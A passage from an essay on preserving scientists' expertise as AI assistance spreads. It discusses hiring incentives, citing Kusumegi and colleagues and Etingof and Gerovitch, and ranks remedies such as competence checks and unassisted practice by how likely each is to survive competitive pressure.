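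Kusumegi and colleagues provide some indirect support. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Polished prose no longer shows that an author knows the subject, so employers need another way to tell. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematics departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when they hire, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. Candidates would then need to understand their work well enough to defend it in person.

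This is still a proposal, and no hiring data seem to show that employers pay more for people who can catch AI's errors. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may instead rely on an author's reputation and university, which would reward established scientists whether or not they had kept their skills. The young mathematicians' comments also suggest that publication counts still matter a lot.

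Even if employers rewarded skill, the benefit would go mainly to the individual scientist. A postdoc who becomes good at finding errors can take that ability to a better job, while the laboratory that gave up working time for practice gets little in return. Scientists would then have a reason to practise in their own time, but it would still be in their supervisors' interest to discourage practice during working hours.

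### Which remedies would last

This list ranks the remedies from most to least likely to survive competition. The ranking is a judgement based on cost, how easily outsiders can see a breach, and who benefits. It does not measure how well each remedy preserves skill.

1. **Competence checks** take about 17 hours a year for each person who signs off important results, and a missed test is obvious. Somebody outside the laboratory has to require them, since American internists largely gave up recertifying when it was voluntary.
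2. **Hands-on curricula** can last because universities control degrees and can hold supervised exams. The laboratory part is more vulnerable, because supervisors who need papers will be tempted to shorten it.
3. **Adversarial validation teams** produce something that others want. A company about to spend millions on a finding has its own reason to pay for a check, but teams that check ordinary papers as a favour will struggle to continue.
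4. **Reserve pools** don't compete with anyone for results, but they usually depend on a single budget, which managers can cut in a quiet year. They also need permanent posts. Samsonau and Pearce note that school research programmes built around one devoted mentor typically shrink or end when that person retires.
5. **Simulation training** costs only a couple of days a year, but a busy group can keep postponing it and nobody outside will know.
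6. **AI assistants that teach** cost very little, but a user with a deadline can switch to an ordinary assistant in seconds.
7. **Required unassisted practice** uses working time, happens largely out of sight and produces nothing to publish. Even some airlines, which answer to a safety regulator, discouraged their pilots from flying by hand.

Scientists might keep practising without AI for longer if they had to prepare for a test than if a rule simply required the practice. A statistician who had to pass an AI-free test every year would have a reason to practise, and nobody would need to inspect the practice sessions. The tests would have to be fairly frequent, or people would cram before each one.
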